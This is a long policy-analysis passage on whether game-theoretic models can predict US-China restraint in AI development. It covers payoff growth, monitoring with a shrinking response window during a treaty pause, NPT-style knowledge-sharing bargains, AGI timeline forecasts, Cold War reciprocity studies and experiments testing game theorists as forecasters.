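Suppose every payoff grows by a fraction g each round. Restraint is then worth R + δ(1 + g)R + δ²(1 + g)²R + …, so δ(1 + g) takes the place of δ throughout the derivation. The grim-trigger condition becomes

**δ(1 + g) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a government with a δ of 0.47 would race if the payoffs stayed constant, because the threshold is 0.5. If all four payoffs grew by 10% a round, δ(1 + g) would be about 0.52 and the government would hold back. Growth increases both the temptation to cheat and the value of future restraint, but it also gives later rounds more weight. Growth at the same rate across all payoffs therefore helps restraint, and if δ(1 + g) reaches 1, the future outweighs any one-time gain.

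Restraint becomes harder to sustain when the temptation to defect, meaning the one-round gain from defecting (T − R), grows faster than the value of future cooperation. With δ at 0.8, keeping restraint brings an extra 2 in every later round (R − P), which is worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8 today. A government therefore resists a temptation of 2. If the temptation grows by 20% a round while R and P stay the same, it reaches 7.2 after seven rounds and 8.6 after eight. Restraint ends in that eighth round because the temptation then exceeds 8.

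Both governments can work this out in advance, so restraint fails from the first round, even though the temptation is then only 2. The same happens when they know which round is the last. In theory, the governments could avoid this failure by agreeing to take turns racing alone later, but the country that waited might never get its turn.

### A jump in the temptation

A jump in T can do similar damage in a single round. Suppose T rises from 5 to 23 for one round because racing then could secure a decisive lead, and that restraint never resumes afterwards. The temptation in that round is 20, far above the 8 that future restraint is worth, so both governments race.

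If the jump comes without warning, with probability q in each round, restraint survives into the next round with probability 1 − q. Each government then discounts future restraint by δ(1 − q) instead of δ. It resists the ordinary temptation of 2 as long as 0.8(1 − q) is at least 0.5, so q can be at most 0.375.

| Chance of a jump per round, q | Value of future restraint | Does a government resist a temptation of 2? |
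|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.375 | 2 | Borderline |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | No |

If both governments know when the jump will come, restraint again unravels from the start, even if the jump is not due until the tenth round. If the jump instead has a 10% chance of coming in each round, it also takes ten rounds on average, but restraint survives until it comes. Better forecasts could therefore make an agreement harder to keep. Even if the exact date stayed uncertain, restraint would unravel if both governments knew that q would rise above 0.375 for good in a particular year, because it would fail in that year and so in every year before it.

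### A pause with a shrinking response window

In Gan's model, for example, the game changes even while both countries comply, because the response window shrinks. Gan wrote the paper with Plan A in mind, an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

Gan's game covers one review period during a pause. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, and if the other refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. If inspectors find a secret advance within the response window, the other country restarts its programme and both race. If they find it too late or not at all, the cheater gets the payoff T.

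Let m be the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a secret advance, and w the response window in months. They catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), in which case the cheater gets P instead of T. Cheating does not pay if

**1 − e^(−mw) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

The right side is the grim-trigger threshold. The chance of catching a cheater in time replaces the discount factor because the punishment now comes within the same period. In this report's notation, Gan's illustrative payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6, so inspectors need a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time.

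As the window shrinks, they have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%. Raising m by one finding a month lowers each country's payoff by 27, and mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff from restraint after monitoring costs |
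|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. They would agree to continue no later than month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm, this last date would be month 10.9 instead.

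The result is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring. If that cost doubles, the countries need a window of almost 14 months and never reach an agreement. If it halves, they can cooperate through month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies because the example's 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, so month 31.8 does not mark a failure of cooperation.

Deterring a breakout is also much easier than preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Raising the chance of catching it to even 50% would lower each country's payoff by 1.56 at the start of the pause, slightly more than the agreement is worth. This would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival might cheat against the rival's own interest.

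In one version of the model, an agreement becomes workable only after a delay and later stops being workable. Gan's underlying scenario puts the chance of catastrophe in an all-out race at 80%. A country facing that risk would rather stay paused than answer a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive. Two governments that failed to reach an agreement at the start might therefore succeed half a year later.

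These dates do not forecast how long a real treaty would last. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and that the paper does not calibrate them. The dates also depend on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the main example, a follower that broke out at the start of the pause would overtake the frozen leader, yet the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

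Gan solves the model separately for each review period, not as an infinitely repeated game, so a known closing date does not undo earlier cooperation as it does in the jump example. Gan leaves repeated renewals unsolved but expects that they could make agreement easier by making the future matter more to current decisions. False alarms, private monitoring and strategic investment in chips could make agreement harder.

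### Rivals that are closer together

In Gan's main example, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. This source of progress fades as the gap closes, which gives the leader more time to respond. A follower with more computing power of its own does not slow down in the same way. The table compares several kinds of rivals with the same payoffs and monitoring costs.

| Rivals | Window at the start, in months | Last month of cooperation |
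|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, follower's research capacity 13% of the leader's (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months apart, 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal computing power | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal in both, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equal in both, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal in both, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

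If two countries are level and any lead is decisive, a cheater wins immediately and no amount of monitoring can deter it. Cheaper monitoring can make an agreement possible in some other cases. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, so two countries with equal computing power could start an agreement even if one was six months behind.

Data on chips suggest that the main example may be too optimistic for the United States and China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share is about 14% of the American share. In Gan's model, research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so China would have about 37% of American research capacity. The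 last month of cooperation would then fall between month 2.5 and month 8. This comparison is rough, since national totals do not show how much computing power either country's leading developers could use for a secret programme.

In the newsletter, Gan also assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, whereas Epoch AI finds that additions to capacity double every nine. Slower growth would instead lengthen the response window.

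### Races that end at an unknown point

In RAND's model, the chance that AGI arrives does not depend on what the countries do. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race in which the countries' research affects that chance. Two states build up stocks of AI knowledge, and one starts ahead. In each round, a state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery and a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might produce transformative AI, which ends the game, but nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.

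The draft proposes a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. In the proposed deal, the lagging state stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing. The restraint is very one-sided, because the leader keeps working towards transformative AI and is certain to get there first.

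In one numerical example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The lagging state prefers to race when it is only one behind, because it has a good chance of overtaking, and the leader stops sharing once its lead reaches three, because it has little to fear. Higher stakes can help sustain the deal. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every size of lead, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share to avoid one.

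The bargain lasts because it keeps the size of the lead constant, so both states face much the same choice in every round. If the leader instead pays its rival cash to stop, the lead grows until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival expects this and returns to racing before the payments end, which gives the leader less reason to start them. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can unravel completely when discoveries come quickly, because the rival can then predict fairly accurately when the payments will stop.

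Gan's results suggest that a constant lead may still not be enough. The states in Stafford and Trager's model have no growing stock of chips, so a lead of two discoveries is worth the same in every round. If computing power grew, the lagging state could close that gap faster each year. The bargain in their model also works best when transformative AI is still many discoveries away.

### When AGI might arrive

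*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports very different forecasts. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected this agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

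The two groups asked about different milestones, but the different definitions do not explain a gap of more than 20 years. The panel's AGI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a lower standard than beating top experts. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

In the illustrative version of RAND's model, restraint is stable only if the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round is above 0.657. If each round lasts a year, the panel's figures imply a chance of roughly 0.97 to 0.98 every year until 2065, which is well above the threshold and fits RAND's assumption of a fixed probability fairly closely. The AI Futures Project's range for AI that beats top experts implies a yearly chance between about 0.40 and 0.69, most of which is below the threshold. If AI that could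 replace the best researchers were already enough to end the game, the chance would be below about 0.54.

However, the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, while an agreement might delay AGI. RAND's model excludes this possibility but can be changed slightly to include it. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in any round in which at least one country races, and keep the illustrative payoffs. Cheating is then worth M + 7.5, where M is the expected AGI payoff when neither country races. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a round of mutual restraint, restraint is worth M + 3p/(1 − p), so it is stable if p is at least about 0.71. An agreement could therefore be stable if it cut the chance of AGI from 50% to less than about 29% a round, but not if it did not delay AGI at all. This assumes that neither government minds waiting for AGI.

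The forecasts themselves have changed, at times sharply. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

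METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. A government that trusted their forecasts could have signed an agreement in August and wanted to leave it in November, even if its rival had done nothing wrong.

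### Whether AI progress follows a smooth trend

If AI capabilities followed a steady trend, governments could at least plan for the changes in the game. One way to check whether they do is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index. Bogaart and colleagues note that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

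The trend had broken before. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author points out that the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The rise was roughly steady before and after that break. OpenAI's models drove the change, while progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The author therefore doubts that AI's contribution to its own development explains Anthropic's acceleration, and suggests that the company may have benefited later from the same training methods.

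The index shows the breaks clearly but does not establish what caused them, and the two explanations have different consequences for restraint. If each company speeds up once and then progresses steadily, the game changes pace occasionally but could remain fairly stable in between. If AI is speeding up its own development, a small lead may soon become a large one, and the temptation to race could grow faster than the value of future restraint.

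Forecasters who extended past trends have mostly expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd's own published projections of the trend to the end of 2026 also proved too low.

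This record is a reason to give the panel's date of 2050 less weight, especially since the panel answered before the November evidence. But forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI automating its own development in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

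Even a smooth index would not guarantee smooth payoffs. Small improvements in finding software flaws may add little to a model's value until it can break into a rival's military networks, when its value jumps. High scores can also overstate what a model is worth. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led the index, met the group's standard for an employee.

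### Stochastic games

Defenders of the models can reply that game theorists solved the basic problem in 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games. In these games, the payoffs depend on a changing state of the world, such as the size of one country's lead, and the players' choices affect how that state changes. Stafford and Trager's model is a stochastic game, and RAND's is a very simple one in which the only change is the arrival of AGI.

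Strategies in a stochastic game can depend on the state, which helps with some of the problems above. In the jump example, the governments could agree in advance that both may race in any round when the temptation reaches 20 and that both will then hold back again. Future restraint would then be worth 8(1 − q), and restraint would survive as long as q was at most 0.75, twice the earlier limit. A jump on a known date would no longer cause restraint to unravel. In the round before the jump, future restraint would still be worth 6.4, because the governments would lose only one round of it.

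This solution works only if both countries can resume the old game after the jump. Prajit Dutta's 1995 folk theorem for stochastic games assumes that the starting state doesn't affect the long-run payoffs that patient players can achieve, or that their opponents can hold them to. That assumption might hold for two fishing fleets whose shared stock recovers after a bad year, but it fails for a race in which one country gains a permanent military advantage, because the losing country may never again have a threat that matters.

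The answer also depends on which strategies the modeller allows. Many stochastic models consider only strategies that depend on the current state of the game. Stafford and Trager point out that James Fearon's 2011 arms-race model has this restriction, which prevents countries from punishing each other for past conduct. Their own model allows such punishments, and their bargain could not work without them.

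Stochastic games also require players to know a great deal more. In the standard repeated game, a government needs to know its discount factor and a few payoffs. In Stafford and Trager's main model, each state knows the size of the lead and eight other quantities:

- the discount factor
- the chance of a discovery
- the chance that a discovery produces transformative AI
- the chance of an accident
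- the cost of an accident
- the value of ordinary advances
- the prize for winning
- the cost of losing

Both states also have to agree on what counts as one discovery, and the draft does not study how they would measure it.

Stafford and Trager show that the bargain does not always require the players to see everything. In one extension, the lagging state can do research in secret. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it shares one on a fixed schedule. The bargain holds in both cases for some parameter values. But the players still know the probabilities, and therefore how much a rival could expect to gain by cheating.

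For AI, even the current state is becoming harder to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. If Washington believed that a jump had occurred and Beijing did not, the United States might race under the agreed exemption while China saw a breach and retaliated. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that better information about rivals' capabilities may raise or lower the risk of disaster, partly because states may discover that their capabilities are far apart.

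## How repeated-game predictions have fared in experiments and past rivalries

A repeated-game model with unrealistic assumptions may still predict what rivals do, but it is hard to test fairly. Games between patient players have so many equilibria that almost any history of a rivalry fits some repeated game. The theory predicts more firmly that restraint should become more common as the future matters more and as cheating becomes easier to see. Laboratory prisoner's dilemma experiments mostly support this, but under much simpler conditions than governments face.

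### Reciprocity among the great powers

Strategies such as tit-for-tat require each side to respond to what the other does. To check whether the great powers behaved this way during the Cold War, political scientists turned to event data. Coders read news reports of what one government did or said to another, score each event on a scale from conflict to cooperation, and combine the scores for each week or month. Researchers can then estimate an equation such as

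Uₜ = aUₜ₋₁ + bSₜ₋₁ + cCₜ₋₁ + error,

where U, S and C are the scores for American, Soviet and Chinese conduct and t is the period. If a is large, Washington mostly repeats what it did before, as a bureaucracy following routines would. If b is large, it responds to Moscow.

Goldstein and Freeman (1991) found in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* that the conduct of all three countries was a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity, though the strength of the responses varied between pairs of countries. In an earlier book, *Three-Way Street* (1990), they recommended combining cooperative initiatives with reciprocal responses. They describe relations among the three countries as improving in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

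The powers went back to cooperating after their crises, which fits a forgiving strategy much better than grim trigger. But this is weak evidence for the repeated-game argument as a whole, because governments may also reciprocate out of anger or habit, without weighing future rounds. Event data also record diplomacy better than they record secret weapons programmes, where cheating would matter most.

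Reciprocity may also be a poor guide to where a rivalry is heading. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, studied 12 pairs of countries or other parties and found reciprocity in nearly all of those in sustained conflict, but reciprocity did not predict long-term changes in cooperation. The researchers concluded that cooperation grew only where the parties responded to each other, to the United States or to both, but that such responses were not enough to produce it. By this reasoning, the exchange of American and Chinese trade restrictions in autumn 2025 shows that each government responds to the other, but not that the two could settle into restraint.

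The end of the Cold War is a harder case for the models. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff's *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* uses event data from 1948 to 1989 to compare three explanations for the Soviet Union's friendlier conduct: Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985, the Soviet arms control initiatives that followed, and American pressure in the early 1980s. Gorbachev's arrival explained the most, and American pressure mattered less. The statistics cannot fully separate a new leader from his policies, or rule out other causes such as the failing Soviet economy. Still, the result suggests that a change inside the Soviet Union mattered more than American strategy, and a model with fixed players and payoffs would miss that change.

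Schneider and colleagues also describe earlier research by Michael McGinnis and John Williams, who found that the superpower rivalry was very resistant to sudden policy changes and other shocks between 1948 and 1978. A forecaster who relied on that record would have had little reason to expect the change that came a few years later.

### Arms races and tacit bargaining

Rivals can slow an arms race without a treaty if each cuts back and watches whether the other follows. George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson examined this tacit bargaining in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), alongside formal negotiation and steps a state takes alone. In later work that Schneider and colleagues summarise, Downs and Rocke found that a large cooperative gesture is most likely to succeed if the rival probably doesn't have Deadlock preferences (preferring the race to mutual restraint), if signals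 are clear, and if the leader takes a long view.

In past arms rivalries, states have reciprocated restraint only some of the time. From 1906 Britain's new Liberal government cut back its battleship programme. Germany passed a law in 1908 that raised its building rate to four large ships a year, and Britain responded by ordering eight in 1909. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did. The Soviet Union responded with conciliatory steps, and the two countries and Britain signed a partial test ban that August. When Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

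Downs and Rocke's conditions can account for all three cases. Germany in 1908 and the United States in 1985 may have preferred to continue, while both superpowers in 1963 wanted to end atmospheric tests. However, the main evidence for those preferences is what the governments later did, so an adviser trying to predict the response would have needed other evidence.

Axelrod and Keohane's 1985 survey drew on studies of arms races, the crisis of 1914, trade wars and bank lending, and concluded that cooperation depends on shared interests, the shadow of the future and the number of players. It has a similar weakness, because the contributors knew how each case had ended when they judged whether these conditions were present. Their work shows that the theory can help organise past cases, which is easier than predicting how new ones will end.

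A strategy can also look better in a simulation than it would be in practice. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a series of conciliatory steps and carry them out whatever the other side's immediate response. Schneider and colleagues report that a version with steadily growing cooperation worked best in Goldstein and Freeman's simulations. But a simulation based on past data assumes that the rival will keep responding as it did before. A rival that knew the concessions would continue anyway might take advantage of them.

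### When a longer future makes conflict more likely

In the prisoner's dilemma, a longer shadow of the future helps cooperation. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested a bargaining game, based on Fearon's 1995 work on the causes of war, in which it should hinder cooperation. Two players, A and B, share a resource worth 1 in each round. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. Fighting reduces each player's payoff by 0.2, and the winner gets the whole resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning a fight is 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later round. The chance that the game continues for another round serves as δ.

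A cannot credibly promise to stay generous after becoming stronger. From the second round on, A will offer B only as much as B could expect from fighting then, which is worth 0.3/(1 − δ) − 0.2 in total. Even if A gives up the whole resource in the first round, peace is therefore worth only

1 + δ[0.3/(1 − δ) − 0.2]

to B, while fighting at once is worth 0.7/(1 − δ) − 0.2.

| δ | Most B can get from peace | B's payoff from fighting at once |
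|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

The border is at 0.5, the same value as the grim-trigger threshold for the standard payoffs. In this game, though, conflict is certain above 0.5 and avoidable below it.

Tingley recruited 72 students and set δ at 0.3 for half of them and 0.7 for the other half. Each student played 11 others once, then played all 11 again. Students earned an average of $17 when δ was 0.3 and $24 when it was 0.7. The table shows how often B rejected A's first offer and so chose to fight.

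| Offers | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 35% | 61% |

The 12-point difference among all offers in the second run is only weak evidence (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test). The 26-point difference among generous offers is much stronger evidence (p below 0.01). The model predicted the direction correctly, but the amounts it predicted were far off. When δ is 0.3, it predicts that A will offer 0.73 and B will accept, but A offered 0.63 on average in the second run and B rejected half of all offers. When δ is 0.7, it predicts that B will always fight.

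If a country expects to fall behind in AI, caring more about the future gives it more reason to sabotage its rival or start a conflict while it is still strong. The usual advice to lengthen the "shadow of the future", which means giving future payoffs more weight, could therefore backfire if the balance of power between the United States and China is about to shift.

The outbreak of war in 1914 can support opposite lessons about patience, depending on which game the analyst thinks the powers were playing. Stephen Van Evera argued in 1985 that cooperation failed because many Europeans expected someone to win control of the continent soon, which shortened the shadow of the future. But German leaders also feared that Russia would become too strong within a few years, and that fear gives a government a reason for war only if it cares about those later years. Tingley points out that Van Evera's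 account also includes long-term worries.

### Game theorists as forecasters

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green tested whether game theorists could forecast decisions in real conflicts. He gave three groups descriptions of six conflicts, most of them disguised, with a list of possible decisions for each. The game theorists chose the decision they thought most likely. A second group, mostly students, did the same using only their own judgement. A third group, also mostly students, acted out the parties' roles, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. The game theorists were right 37% of the time, the unaided judges 28% and the role-players 64%.

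The game theorists' small advantage came from a single case, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a dangerous product. The case involved no interaction with an opponent. When Armstrong (2002) excluded it in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, game theorists were right 28% of the time, the same rate as chance.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped the drug case and added three others. The combined results cover 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists, 354 by unaided judges and 105 by role-players.

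| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
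| Syria and Iraq's dispute over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Critics questioned whether these studies tested game theory at all. Green acknowledges there is no sign that the game theorists built formal models. In the first study, they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and five economics students who rated how far their explanations applied game theory gave an average score of 2.2 out of 10. Green replies that the game theorists knew the purpose of the study and would presumably have used the theory if they had thought it would help. Forecasts with higher ratings were right slightly more often, 42% of the time against 37%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. More experienced game theorists did no better than newcomers.

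The choice of cases also drew criticism. Green had written to 558 game theorists, and only 21 supplied forecasts. Most of those who gave a reason for declining said they were too busy, but six said game theory was unsuited to the problems. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that forecasting individual conflicts was "not what game theory is good at". Green therefore chose conflicts for the second study that resembled those game theorists had tried to predict in published work. Game theorists' forecasts for these new cases were right about 39% of the time, mainly because of the water dispute.

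That dispute is the only one of the eight between states. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow to Iraq, and both countries were massing troops on the border. Six of the eight game theorists correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. Game theorists may therefore predict interstate conflicts better than their overall average suggests, but one case is not enough to establish that.

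Eight conflicts are also a small sample, however many people forecast them, and Green compiled most of the lists of decisions after the conflicts were over. Armstrong's favourable assessment was not independent, because he worked with Green. Before the reviewers had seen the first paper, he had also arranged for the journal to accept it as long as Green responded reasonably to their concerns. The results give policymakers a reason to doubt that expertise in game theory makes a person's forecast more reliable, but they do not show that formal models forecast badly.

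### Whether a model has to predict

Stephen Walt's article *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999) began a wider dispute about formal models. In his view, formal work on international security did well on logical consistency but produced few new ideas and seldom tested them carefully against evidence. A consistent theory can still be trivial or false, so Walt saw no reason to prefer a formal model to a less precise theory that explained more.

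Several modellers replied later that year. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow argued that consistency has to come first, because a contradictory argument can support any prediction and no evidence can count against it. Frank Zagare gave the example of nuclear deterrence. Many strategists had assumed that leaders were rational and that nuclear war was the worst possible outcome, but also that these leaders would carry out a threat to start one. Formal analysis made the contradiction hard to ignore. Robert Powell added that a model lets critics see which assumption produces which conclusion.

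A model can disprove a universal claim without data, because a single consistent counterexample is enough. The grim trigger strategy disproves the claim that rivals can never cooperate without an enforcer, and Fearon's bargaining model disproves the claim that a longer future always favours peace. But the claim that monthly inspections would keep the United States and China from racing is a forecast, so a model used to support it needs to predict behaviour accurately.

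Walt's complaint is strongest when two internally consistent models have opposite policy implications. A prisoner's dilemma implies that making the future matter more helps, while Fearon's model implies that it does harm when power is about to shift. Only evidence about the United States and China can show which model fits them better.

Roth, Erev and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, point out that enough data can reject a theory that is still a useful approximation. In Tingley's experiment, for example, the model's predicted offers were wrong, but its prediction about δ found some support. The economist Robert Wilson took a more modest view in an interview that Green quotes, saying that game theory gives no specific answers but tells people "these are the things to take into account". A government could use the models to identify what to consider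 without trusting their thresholds.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The models have not been tested on AI restraint because the United States and China have never agreed to limit AI development. The closest agreements are much narrower. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding of 2026 applies a similar idea to military decisions more generally. Even if both governments keep these promises, that would be little evidence of how they would act in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither is known to want machines making such decisions alone. Downs, Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in 1996 that states may comply with treaties so often because they mostly sign ones that require little of them.

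Nuclear arms control provides better evidence that rivals can sustain burdensome limits, but the conditions were easier than they may be for AI. Each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and each had enough protected weapons that a small violation by the other would not have been decisive. A secret AI training run could be harder to detect than a missile silo and more consequential than a small arms violation.

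The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to the AI problem because small, ordinary-looking laboratories can hide a weapons programme, and the treaty provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, as the theory would predict when cheating is hard to detect. Yet the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, appears to have kept to the treaty. Its leaders saw little military use for the weapons, so the country probably had little to gain from cheating and was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that badly want the most capable AI are likely to have a stronger incentive to cheat.

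Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would respond to δ in the opposite direction from the students in the laboratory experiment. That seems reasonable, but the size of the effect could be very different with national survival at stake. The effect was also larger once students had played 11 opponents, and the United States and China would have no such practice before an AI agreement. War games could provide some practice, and they would also resemble the role-playing that produced the most accurate forecasts in Green's studies.

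## Which lessons survive the objections

A model's general advice can be useful even if its numbers are unreliable. A lesson survives an objection to one of the model's assumptions if it still follows when a plausible alternative replaces that assumption. For example, the lesson "detect cheating quickly" follows from a model that treats each country as one player. If it also follows when companies can cheat on their own, it survives the objection that a country is not one player.

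### Checking a result against several models

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Levins (1966) recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He examined the idea that species in unpredictable environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions, using three models: one with two kinds of habitat, one with a continuous range of conditions, and one that represented genes. All three supported the idea.

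In his second example, two models agree because they share a doubtful feature, so their agreement is misleading. A standard equation for population growth implies that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations, and so does a model of many predators and prey. But in both, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which is not what biologists mean by a growth rate. Adding deaths from outside predators to the first equation can reverse the result.

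The philosophers Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* that economists routinely use Levins's method. They separate assumptions about the mechanism under study from those that only make the mathematics solvable. Changing the second kind shows whether a result depends on them. Fudenberg and Koh do this in their work on AI. Their main model assumes that profits grow exponentially with capability, but they also allow a much wider range of profit functions. They find that, as long as the hazard stays below a ceiling, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms would always rather pace together than race together. The result therefore holds without exponential profits, though it still requires each firm to see the other's progress.

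Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models may agree only because of what they have in common. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that agreement alone is not evidence about the world. But they reply that economists who trust the shared mechanism more than the mathematical shortcuts should become more confident in a result when they learn that it does not depend on the shortcuts. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni 2012), a later reply to critics, addresses the complaint that models are rarely independent enough for this to work.

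That complaint is serious for AI restraint because nearly all the models assume that governments compare expected payoffs and choose the better option. If leaders acted from anger or habit, those models would all be wrong. Some models also share inputs. Gan takes the size of the lead, the speed of AI progress and the danger of a race from an AI Futures Project scenario, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement for advice.

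### Answering cheating in time

Cheating is less tempting if the rival can respond before the cheater benefits. This is true across a wide range of payoffs and discount factors. It is also true when a company cheats without its government's knowledge, since the rival has to stop the work whoever ordered it. Fast detection makes restraint possible, but it does not make either government expect the other to hold back.

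How quickly a violation must be detected can change during an agreement. In Gan's example, finding a breakout after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. Gan also cites a US government assessment of the START nuclear treaty that distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation matters and having countermeasures ready. Better sensors help little if officials then spend a year judging the violation and preparing countermeasures.

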